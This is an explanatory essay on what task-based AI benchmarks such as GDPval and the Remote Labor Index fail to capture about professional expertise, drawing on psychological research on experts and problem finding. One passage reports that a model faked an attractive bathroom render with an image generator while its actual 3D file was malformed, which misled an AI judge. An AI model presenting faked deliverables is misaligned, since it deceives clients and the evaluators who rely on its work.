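# What Task-Based Benchmarks Miss About Professional Expertise, Including Alignment Research

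## Task benchmarks and what their scores are taken to show

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Early benchmarks for language models resembled school exams, with questions that had one right answer. Developers have since moved toward tests based on work tasks. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a progression from exam-style questions to fixing software bugs, and then to freelance programming jobs with real payouts. A task-based benchmark is a fixed set of defined work tasks, each with given inputs and a set method for scoring the output. The output may be a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a floor plan.

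People take a high score as evidence that AI could do much of the work of lawyers, engineers or accountants. They now apply the same reasoning to scientific research, including research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. How far the reasoning holds depends on how much of the profession's work the tasks cover. Three parts of professional work are especially hard to test: problem finding (noticing and framing a problem before anyone tries to solve it), judgment under ambiguity (deciding when goals or standards are unclear and competent people may disagree), and tacit knowledge (what people show in their work but have not stated, or cannot state).

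### How a task benchmark is built

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in the autumn of 2025, includes a task for audio and video technicians. The testing company Artificial Analysis reproduces the task in full on the page for its own version, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The AI model must act as a touring band's technician and draw a stage plot, the one-page diagram that lets the crew at each venue set up before the band arrives. The request describes five musicians. The drummer also sings, does not use in-ear monitors, and wants a loudspeaker diagonally in front, at about the ten o'clock position, that carries both main vocalists' voices. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The plot must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top, and the loudspeakers numbered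 counterclockwise from stage right. It can omit extra drum microphones because the sound staff at each venue will handle them.

Before any model saw this task, people had selected it from everything a touring technician does, written the request, supplied the inputs, fixed the form of the output, and decided how to score the result and which human work to compare it with. Much of the technician's knowledge went into the request and the inputs. A real technician learns about the ten o'clock position by talking to the drummer, or by getting it wrong one night, but the test provides it. Providing it is reasonable, since two plots based on different guesses about the drummer would be very hard to compare, but it removes part of the job from the test.

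The choice of occupations matters as much as the wording of the tasks. GDPval covers occupations chosen for their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call that a mistake. They argue that anyone tracking the most advanced models should test the fields where those models will matter most. Their own benchmark therefore omits government and real estate and adds chip design, quantitative trading and alignment. Neither choice is wrong as such, because the two benchmarks are meant to answer different questions, and a model can look better or worse depending on which question the test-maker chose.

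Scoring often relies on a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an output. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes a typical case, with 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that would take a professional 1.8 hours each on average. Each task has between one and ten pass-or-fail criteria, about four on average. A language model checks them one by one, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Rubrics make scoring cheap and repeatable, but a quality that the rubric's writer did not think to list, or could not put into words, has no effect on the score.

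### GDPval in detail

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on human comparison instead, and its designers documented their choices unusually well. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of United States GDP, and within each sector they looked for the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. To decide what counted as digital, they had a language model classify every task listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and similar ratings, were digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year and include software developers, registered nurses, lawyers, real estate agents and first-line supervisors of police.

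Professionals from those occupations wrote the tasks from their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220, five for each occupation. The headline description gives an average of seven hours of expert work per task. The detailed statistics for the full set give a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four, so a few very long tasks raise the mean.

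Each task went through at least three human reviews. In one, a reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the context provided. This check is sensible for a test, but it also filters out work that depends on knowledge of the client, the firm or the project's history that nobody wrote into the file.

Each grader was a professional from the relevant occupation, who received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The team drew three outputs from each model for each of the 220 public tasks, and three people graded every output. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and one of them, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders judged the work of the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus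 4.1, to be as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The 47.6% figure is the share of comparisons in which the model beat or tied the human expert, not the share of anyone's job it could do. Because ties count in the model's favour, an equally good human competitor would score somewhat above 50%. A win rate also treats all losses alike, though an employer would care a good deal about the difference between a clumsy slide and a wrong diagnosis. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review deliverables on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

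The designers also left out physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between individuals. Each request contains the full context, whereas the designers note that in real work it often takes effort to find out the context and decide what to work on. GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the requests. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. GDPval begins after that conversation, with the brief already chosen. It also allows only one attempt, so nobody revises the brief after the client has read it. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that someone can write down.

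The benchmark excludes, explicitly or through its design, much of problem finding, judgment under ambiguity and tacit knowledge. Even among tasks that have been written down, the public set covers only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count, about 14%. Its coverage of broader categories is better, with 25 of 35 O*NET skills included.

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but the latest standings do not show how they now compare with professionals. Artificial Analysis runs the GDPval tasks with models that can browse the web and execute commands, then converts blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players by who beat whom. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points either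 way, so the three are effectively tied. The company anchors the scale by setting another AI model at 1,600, and the scale includes no human professionals. Ratings from different versions of the test also cannot be compared directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 on the previous version, but the same model scored 1,767 on the current one.

### Freelance projects and long workflows

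In October 2025, a month after GDPval's launch, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result, with the best AI agent completing 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; the longest took more than 100 hours and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the human's finished work. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the human's did. The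 share of projects that meet this standard is called the "automation rate".

Both teams described their tasks as real and economically valuable, and both compared AI with professionals, yet the best scores differed by a factor of nearly twenty. Mazeika and colleagues say the gap arises because GDPval contains particular kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, rather than whole projects. Differences in file formats and in the standard of acceptance probably contribute too. In October 2025, either score alone would have given a badly skewed picture of what AI could do for an employer.

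Later scores were much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name, about twice the 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and the 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the earlier rise, from 2.5% to 15.8%, came from giving the agents better tools, more time and feedback. By July the testers were giving each agent more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise drafts and send them back. An employer could provide all of that too, so the gain is still real, but it can't be credited to the model alone.

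Fable 5.2's lead is also specific to this benchmark. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, its rating is 1830, slightly below Opus 5.5's. Two models can be nearly equal at producing documents and spreadsheets from a full request but differ widely on freelance projects, which suggests that neither test is a good measure of general professional ability.

The length of a task is also not a good guide to how hard it is for AI. GDPval's win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks grew longer. On the freelance projects, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the number of hours a human needed rose. Current models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

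The Remote Labor Index has people judge each deliverable as a whole instead of using a detailed rubric. In early trials, its designers found that a deliverable could satisfy every item on a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design work. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models, but the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was untextured and malformed.

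Although the projects were real commissions, they do not cover the whole of freelance work. The freelancer who had done each job supplied the brief and the inputs, to ensure that they contained enough information to complete it. The designers excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as search engine optimisation), and projects that required human interaction, so the agent has a document in place of a client. The 41.3% is therefore a success rate on projects that somebody had already discussed, scoped and written up. It is a remarkable score, given that the best agent managed 2.5% thirteen months earlier.

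*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the most ambitious scope of these benchmarks, with 1,490 task instances in 55 fields. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley built it with more than 250 industry experts and has released 150 of the instances. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each task had to represent real practice, involve a whole workflow rather than a single operation, and produce output that a program or an unambiguous rubric could check.

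One drawback of the verifiability rule is that it excludes some tasks that require judgment. In one of the team's own examples, they would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game with a particular piece of software, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. Both tasks require a lot of technical skill, but only the rejected one requires the agent to decide what would make a good game.

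In June 2026 the strongest combination of model and software scored below 50% on the easiest tier of this benchmark and below 10% on the hardest, where the average rate of complete passes was under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The June and September figures do not establish a trend, because the benchmark gives each task a score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI does not specify in its table whether its percentages count complete passes or average the partial credit.

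Sun and colleagues write that they hope a high score will show that an agent is ready for sustained and valuable work in the profession, beyond merely answering questions about it. They are using performance on tasks as evidence for a claim about professions.

### From task to profession

A task is a piece of work with a defined end. A job is a position that someone holds, and it includes deciding which tasks to do, in what order, when to stop, and what to do when a task turns out to have been the wrong one. A profession is a group of people who share knowledge, train newcomers, and maintain the standards by which they judge one another's work. Drafting a brief is a task, looking after a client's case is a job, and the legal profession defines what makes a brief competent. Even a model that could do every computer task would leave part of most jobs undone, because using a computer is only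 one of the many tasks they involve. Mollick (2026) makes this point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, while arguing that Fable 5.2 comes close to general intelligence at computer work.

People who design tests for humans use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability, or "construct", it is said to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose work shaped how educational testers use the idea, held that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test by itself. He described two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the ability, as a driving test held entirely in an empty car park would. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary for reasons that have little to do with the ability.

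On this view, validity belongs to a particular reading of GDPval's scores rather than to the benchmark itself. The scores support quite well the reading that a model can produce a professional-looking deliverable from a complete request. They support the reading that a model "approaches the competence of a lawyer" much less well, because the parts of a lawyer's competence that GDPval's designers excluded could be strong, weak or missing without changing the score. Scores can also change when professional competence does not. GPT-5 initially put stray black squares into more than half of its PDFs. A general instruction to check its formatting eliminated them and, with the other checks in the same prompt, raised the model's win rate by five percentage points without making it any better at accounting or nursing.

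Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models averaged 65% on the scoring criteria, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026). Their article, *We tried to automate Epoch*, attributes the gap between benchmarks and real work partly to the habit of testing what is easy to grade and partly to developers training models to score well on benchmarks. A follow-up in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Eleven tasks at one organisation are thin evidence about work in general, but they illustrate that a piece of work may earn two thirds of the marks and still fall short of what an employer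 would accept.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People arguing about automation tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that a benchmark omits some ability, that AI lacks that ability, and that lacking it prevents automation.

The stage plot request already includes the drummer's preferences, so the task doesn't test whether a model can find out what each musician needs. A model might be excellent or hopeless at interviewing musicians and get the same score. Neither the omission nor a perfect score is therefore evidence of whether AI can do this. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but testing whether it asks musicians good questions would require letting it talk to some.

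If someone ran that trial and the model did badly, the result would be real evidence of a missing ability, though it could become outdated, as the Remote Labor Index shows. It would not show that the technician's work is safe from automation. The band's manager could send each musician a one-page form and pass the answers to the model. Or one technician could interview the members of ten bands and leave all the drawing to software, which would automate most of the hours even though the model still lacked the ability. The missing ability would prevent automation only under further conditions, for instance if supplying the missing part took a person about as long as doing the whole job, or if nobody could tell that the model had misunderstood the drummer until the band was on stage. Those conditions depend on how people organise and check the work, which neither the benchmark nor a test of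 the missing ability would measure.

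## What research on experts has found

Psychologists have studied skilled work since at least the 1890s, when William Bryan and Noble Harter followed telegraph operators as they learned their trade. Later researchers often picked their experts by reputation, education and years on the job, and some of these experts turned out to be no better than anyone else. Ericsson (2006) lists several cases in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*. Physics professors at Berkeley did not consistently beat students on introductory physics problems. Wine experts who could not see the label did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers. Clinical psychologists with long training and experience had no more success with patients than those with less.

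In 1991 Ericsson and Jacqui Smith therefore proposed defining an expert as someone whose performance on representative tasks in the field is reproducibly superior. This excludes lucky diagnoses and success on tasks that have little to do with the work. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) contrast this approach with indirect signs of expertise such as credentials, educational level and other people's ratings. A person can have a licence, a senior title and thirty years in the profession without being an expert by Ericsson and Smith's definition.

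### Years of experience

Large reviews also find a gap between experience and skill. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 studies in *Systematic review* (2005) that related doctors' age or time in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. More than half suggested that performance declined over the years, according to *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Ling, 2005). Choudhry called the results "paradoxical", since most people assume that experience improves care (quoted in Harvard, 2005).

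It is hard to say how much of the decline comes from experience itself. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that doctors with more years in practice are also older, left medical school longer ago, may have learned standards that have since changed, and may have lost broad skills by specialising. In surgery, however, more experienced doctors tend to provide safer care.

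Outside medicine, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled 44 samples covering 11,785 workers in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*. The correlation between prior experience and job performance was .06, so experience accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in performance. The figure covers only experience gained before joining the current employer, and prior experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have just started. Employers may also hire inexperienced applicants mainly when they have other strengths, which would weaken the correlation among those hired.

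Ericsson reports that even very talented people usually need about ten years in a field to win at an international level; the chess player Bobby Fischer needed nine to become a grandmaster. But he also reports that most professionals reach an acceptable level and stay there. Those who keep improving do so by working on particular weaknesses, which routine work rarely requires.

### What chess players and physicists notice

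In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. The masters were better at thinking of the right moves to consider. After looking at a board for about five seconds, they could also rebuild the position from memory, typically placing 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly.

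Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with three people: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped with both kinds of board, so the master's advantage had to come from knowing chess. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. Someone who can hold only about five things in mind can remember 20 pieces if each thing is a group of four.

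Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments have changed the result somewhat. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. They found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material, with a correlation of .41, or .29 after a correction for unpublished null results. They argue that this supports the chunk theory, because a few familiar patterns will turn up by chance on a scrambled board and experts know more patterns.

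The recall test indicates chess skill in people because they acquire that kind of memory by playing and studying chess. A phone camera can't play chess, but it would outscore the master on both kinds of board. A task that separates human experts from beginners may therefore be useless for judging a machine, which can do the task in another way. Choosing a good move is a safer test because it is part of playing chess.

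A physics study found a similar result with a task closer to experts' actual work. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but sorted the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students mostly sorted by physical principle, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

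In a smaller follow-up, Chi and colleagues had two physicists and two novices think aloud. One problem concerned a block that falls onto a spring and compresses it. One physicist suggested conservation of energy after reading only that the block drops from a height, and ended by equating the block's potential energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring. For a block of mass M that falls a height h onto a spring with constant k and compresses it by x, that gives Mg(h + x) = ½kx². A novice misjudged what kind of problem it was, remembering F = Mg for gravity and F = kx for the spring and setting them equal because both contained a force. The result, x = Mg/k, is the compression once the block has come to rest, and it leaves out the height of the fall.

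Again the samples were tiny, and the study probably exaggerated the difference between experts and novices, which is real but a matter of degree. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with about 400 students. In the class with the most mathematics, 73% made a category based on energy principles, which none of the eight undergraduates in 1981 had done. The choice of problems does not explain this, because even in a class with less mathematics, 31% of students applied energy principles to the seven original problems that survive. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that superficial similarities also impaired experts' judgments of which problems had similar solutions.

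### Studying experts through tasks

Ericsson and Smith's method for studying expertise begins with finding representative situations that capture what makes someone good in the field and call for immediate action. For chess, researchers take positions from masters' games that are not publicly available and ask players for the best move. They give experts and less skilled people the same situation under the same conditions. Ordinary play does not allow this comparison, because no two games reach the same middle position. Once the experts have performed better in the laboratory, researchers trace how they do it. They may ask people to think aloud, or change the task, as Chase and Simon did by scrambling the boards. *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* puts reproducing the superior performance first because researchers need to observe it before they can analyse it.

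The method has worked in very different fields. Typists copy the same text for a fixed time. Musicians play a piece and then try to repeat it exactly, and experts vary much less between performances. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* adds medical diagnosis, where specialists are far more likely to be right than advanced medical students.

All of these are defined tasks with scored results, so anyone who argues that no set of tasks can capture expertise would have to reject much of what psychologists know about it. A task benchmark can test expertise if its tasks are representative, but "representative" has two meanings here. Patwardhan and colleagues, who built GDPval, asked professionals to rate how representative each task was of their occupation, which mostly concerns whether the task is typical. For Ericsson and Smith, a representative task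 is one on which better practitioners reliably do better. Few musicians have to repeat a performance exactly, but doing so requires a control that distinguishes good musicians. Filling in a routine chart is typical of a nurse's day but may not distinguish good nurses from average ones.

GDPval compares models with professionals, but it doesn't compare strong professionals with weak ones. To show that its tasks are representative in Ericsson and Smith's sense, someone would have to test professionals whose quality is known from other evidence, such as their patients' outcomes, and check whether the better ones score higher.

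The expert-performance method has its own gap, because it requires someone to present the situation to the expert. Ericsson acknowledges that experts normally perform in complex and unique circumstances, but says that in most fields they must also be able to perform in situations that others present to them. This describes a doctor seeing a patient much better than it describes a scientist spending months choosing a question, or a lawyer noticing a risk the client never mentioned. Psychologists know most about how experts respond to problems they are given, which is also what most benchmarks test.

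### Routine and adaptive experts

Two people can perform equally well on familiar tasks but differ greatly when conditions change. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast, accurate and automatic, but only while the materials and constraints stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones.

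Their example of routine skill is an amateur gardener who grows African violets in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. The gardener follows instructions and may never learn what conditions the plants need. A farmer working outdoors has to deal with unusual weather and plant disease, and gradually learns why each step matters. As long as the greenhouse works, nobody can tell from the flowers whether the gardener understands what they need.

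Routine expertise can still be impressive. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus masters who calculate on an imagined abacus and can repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards. The masters' memory for letters or fruit names is ordinary, at around seven items.

Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people are more likely to become adaptive experts when their materials vary, when they can experiment without losing a reward, and when those around them value understanding over speed. They admit that there was little evidence for this. In one of their own experiments, students who expected their translation of a letter to be evaluated spent longer on it and looked up more words, but did less to bring out what the letter only implied.

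Either routine or adaptive expertise could produce a high score on a benchmark task with complete inputs and a fixed output format, so the score does not establish which one a model has. A test could still be designed to tell them apart. Chi and colleagues wrote pairs of physics problems that were identical except for the question, so that people who sorted by appearance would wrongly group them together. Similarly, a benchmark for lawyers could use two nearly identical contracts under different national laws, where the right advice for one would be a serious mistake for the other.

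### Who the human experts are

A claim that a model has reached "expert level" on a benchmark depends on whom the benchmark's designers tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, warns that such claims are hard to interpret if it is unclear what kind of expert took part. It asks developers to report how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they recruited them. This information is useful, but qualifications are among the signs of expertise that Ericsson and Smith set out to replace.

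Most benchmark designers nonetheless rely on credentials and experience. GDPval's professionals needed at least four years of experience and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and they had to pass an interview and a quiz. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, required a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, along with at least a year of laboratory experience and two years of programming in Python. For *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, 74.4% of the people in the human baseline had doctorates. Credentials and experience are a sensible way to exclude unqualified people, but they are weak evidence that the rest are unusually good.

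Some recruiters look more closely at how candidates think. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes panels of experts whose standards are used to calibrate automated judges. The organisers consider subject knowledge insufficient, so candidates first work through cases, some of them ambiguous, and are assessed on how carefully they reason. This comes closer to measuring performance, though it relies on the organisers' own idea of good reasoning.

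The way designers combine human scores also matters. *ABC-Bench* uses the average human score. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill in designing machine-learning experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its baseline. If two experts score 50 and 80 on a task and a model scores 70, the model beats their average of 65 but not the best score. The best score also tends to rise as more people try, so two benchmarks that use it can still set very different standards. *TasteVal* set a fairly demanding standard, paying each of its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

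The right baseline depends on the claim. A model that matches the average qualified accountant has not matched an expert in Ericsson and Smith's sense, but it could still do a lot of accounting work, because average accountants do most of it. The gap between average and best matters more in research, where one very good idea can be worth more than many competent ones.

### Expertise in directing AI

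*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) argues that knowledge workers increasingly need "orchestration expertise", the ability to direct AI systems, judge work they may not be able to do themselves, and take responsibility for the result. It describes three stages in acquiring this expertise. Practitioners first realise that their existing skills are no longer enough, then learn through practice when to rely on AI, and finally ask whether the work itself should change.

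The paper's main case is an accountant it calls Maya, with 15 years of experience in restaurant accounting. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in Power BI, a data-visualisation program she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code, which didn't work. She made progress once she began asking ChatGPT to explain the steps and checking its results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. Through these checks she noticed, for example, that it had returned figures for a whole year when she had asked for particular days. She also got help from other people, including a financial controller in Mexico City who showed her how to structure the data.

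Maya is one anonymised client from a project that one author led, so her story can't show how common such success is. She also had trustworthy figures to compare with the AI's. When nobody has the right answer yet, no such figures exist, and it is an open question how far her 15 years of experience would have helped.

Experts who use AI also have to convey how uncertain its results are. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) uses the term "artificial certainty" for the danger that uncertain results will look settled. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), experts who moderated the AI's output kept their authority, while those who amplified it too much risked creating this false impression.

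Rousse and Scapini worry that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people develop the judgment to supervise it, though they note that researchers still dispute why junior hiring has fallen. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Expertise, and the Role of HRD*, Ardichvili and Harmon ask how people will become experts if they no longer work through hard problems and make mistakes. Hatano and Inagaki's theory that people learn to adapt by coping with variation themselves gives some reason for concern. Researchers do not yet know how good the judgment of people trained alongside AI will be.

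If experts now work with AI, comparing a model with people working without it only partly shows whether their work can be automated. *ABC-Bench* prohibited AI assistance and used screenshots to check for it. *TasteVal* gave its human experts an AI system to write their code, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. These restrictions help to compare a person's abilities with a model's. An employer deciding whether to keep an expert needs to compare the AI alone with the AI directed by an expert, because a model that outperforms every unaided professional could still do noticeably better work under a professional's direction.

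## Problem finding

Problem finding includes noticing, framing and choosing a problem. It is easy to confuse with solving problems, clarifying instructions or generating ideas. Suppose a city library hires a consultant to shorten the queue at its front desk. Recommending a second clerk would solve the stated problem, asking which hours the library means would clarify the instruction, and listing twenty ways to serve people faster would generate ideas. The consultant would find a different problem by spending a morning at the desk and noticing that most people are queuing because the online renewal page is broken.

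These activities overlap in practice. A clarifying question may reveal the broken page, and someone may discover halfway through a solution that it solves the wrong problem. But a consultant can be good at solving, clarifying and brainstorming and still never think to look at the website, so a test of those skills could miss this weakness.

### Presented and discovered problems

In 1973 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, called a problem well structured if there is a definite test for whether a solution is right and the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and the possible steps between them. Ill-structured problems lack some of these features. An architect designing a house, for example, starts with a budget and a client's vague wishes, and nobody can list all the possible houses in advance. Simon thought that architects cope by recalling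 further requirements as they go and by breaking the design into smaller, well-structured problems, such as the heating or the roof. In his view, much of the effort goes into structuring the problem, but this takes no special kind of thinking.

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, gave more weight to the early stage, which he called "problem setting" in 1983. In this stage, practitioners decide what to pay attention to and how to frame it. Engineers know how to build a road, but engineering technique does not settle which road to build, because that decision involves geography, money and politics all at once.

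Simon later cited computer programs as evidence for his view, including BACON, which could rediscover scientific laws from data. In a reply included in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, a collection of earlier papers, Csikszentmihalyi (2014) objects that BACON found regularities only in data that its programmers had selected because they already knew the regularities were there. The original scientists had to work out which data mattered. He argues that a bright high school student could eventually make the same discoveries from the same information, and nobody would call the student creative for it. He nonetheless expected that programs might one day replicate creative processes.

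Anyone who writes a benchmark task is in the position of BACON's programmers. The psychologist Jacob Getzels distinguished "presented" from "discovered" problems by how much of the problem, the method and the standard for a good solution is known at the start. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984), in *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, use finding the area of a rectangle as an example of a presented problem. With a discovered problem, the first step is to realise that something is not as good as it should be. A benchmark's author has to know what the problem is to decide what a good solution looks like and which information is relevant, so most of the problem finding is done before a model sees the task.

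### The art students

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi wanted to watch people find problems and chose art because they could see a drawing take shape. In a studio at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, they laid out 27 objects, including grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat, a gear shift, a lens and a prism. Thirty-one male students in their last two years came in one at a time. Each picked whatever objects he liked, arranged them on a second table and drew until he felt the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs.

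The researchers scored how many objects each student touched before he began to draw, how unusual his choices were compared with other students', and how closely he explored the objects. Moving an object from one table to the other earned one point for exploration. Feeling its weight or holding it up to his eyes earned two, and experimenting with it, such as by looking through the prism or folding the hat into new shapes, earned three. A student who both examined an object in this way and experimented with it earned five. Once he was drawing, they recorded how late the final structure of the picture appeared, whether he switched materials or rearranged the objects, and how far the picture departed from the arrangement in front of him.

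Five well-known artists and critics rated the drawings for craftsmanship, originality and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made them. The combined score for behaviour before drawing correlated .54 with originality and .40 with overall value. Its correlation with craftsmanship was only .28, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. The judges found the drawings of students who explored more to be more original, but not clearly better crafted.

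In the original 1971 paper, exploring the objects beforehand (.58) and altering the composition while drawing (.61) predicted originality much better than settling on a structure late. The share of drawing time that passed before the final structure appeared had a correlation of .08 with originality. In a later introduction, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred drawings whose final form was unrecognisable in the early photographs, which is a stronger claim than the 1971 result for this very similar measure supports.

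The link with careers comes from a follow-up. According to Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, sales and dealers. Those who had looked for problems in the studio were far more successful as artists. Of the 11 who had done so least, eight had left art altogether. (Sawyer, a former student of Csikszentmihalyi, also writes that the students had one hour to draw, whereas the 1971 paper specifies no time limit.)

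This evidence is only suggestive. The judges barely agreed about originality. A single judge's rating had a reliability of .31, although combining all five judges' ratings raised it to .69. One judge equated originality with "honesty" and "naivete". The participants were men at one school who made one drawing each, and the researchers warn against concluding that handling many objects causes originality. Students who cared more about art may have both explored more and stuck with art longer. Careers also depend on other things. Women at the school had outscored the men on creativity tests and received better ratings from their teachers, yet 18 years after graduation none of them was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established.

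Even so, the study let each student choose what to draw, so the researchers could see how they chose. Few AI benchmarks leave this kind of choice open.

### GDPval with less context

Patwardhan and colleagues came a little closer to this by rewriting the GDPval tasks to be less complete. The new requests averaged 42% of their original length and no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, or exactly how to format the result. Human experts rated GPT-5's work lower on these versions, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public task set, so the results are not comparable with the main GDPval scores.

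The experiment mostly tested whether the model could work out "where to get the necessary inputs", although Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as also testing "figuring out what to work on". The shortened requests still specified the kind of deliverable, and the missing instructions concerned how to produce it. Some of the drop may come from formatting, since a model that does not know the expected format can lose a comparison on appearance. The team also reports no trial in which professionals worked from the shortened requests, and they might have done worse as well.

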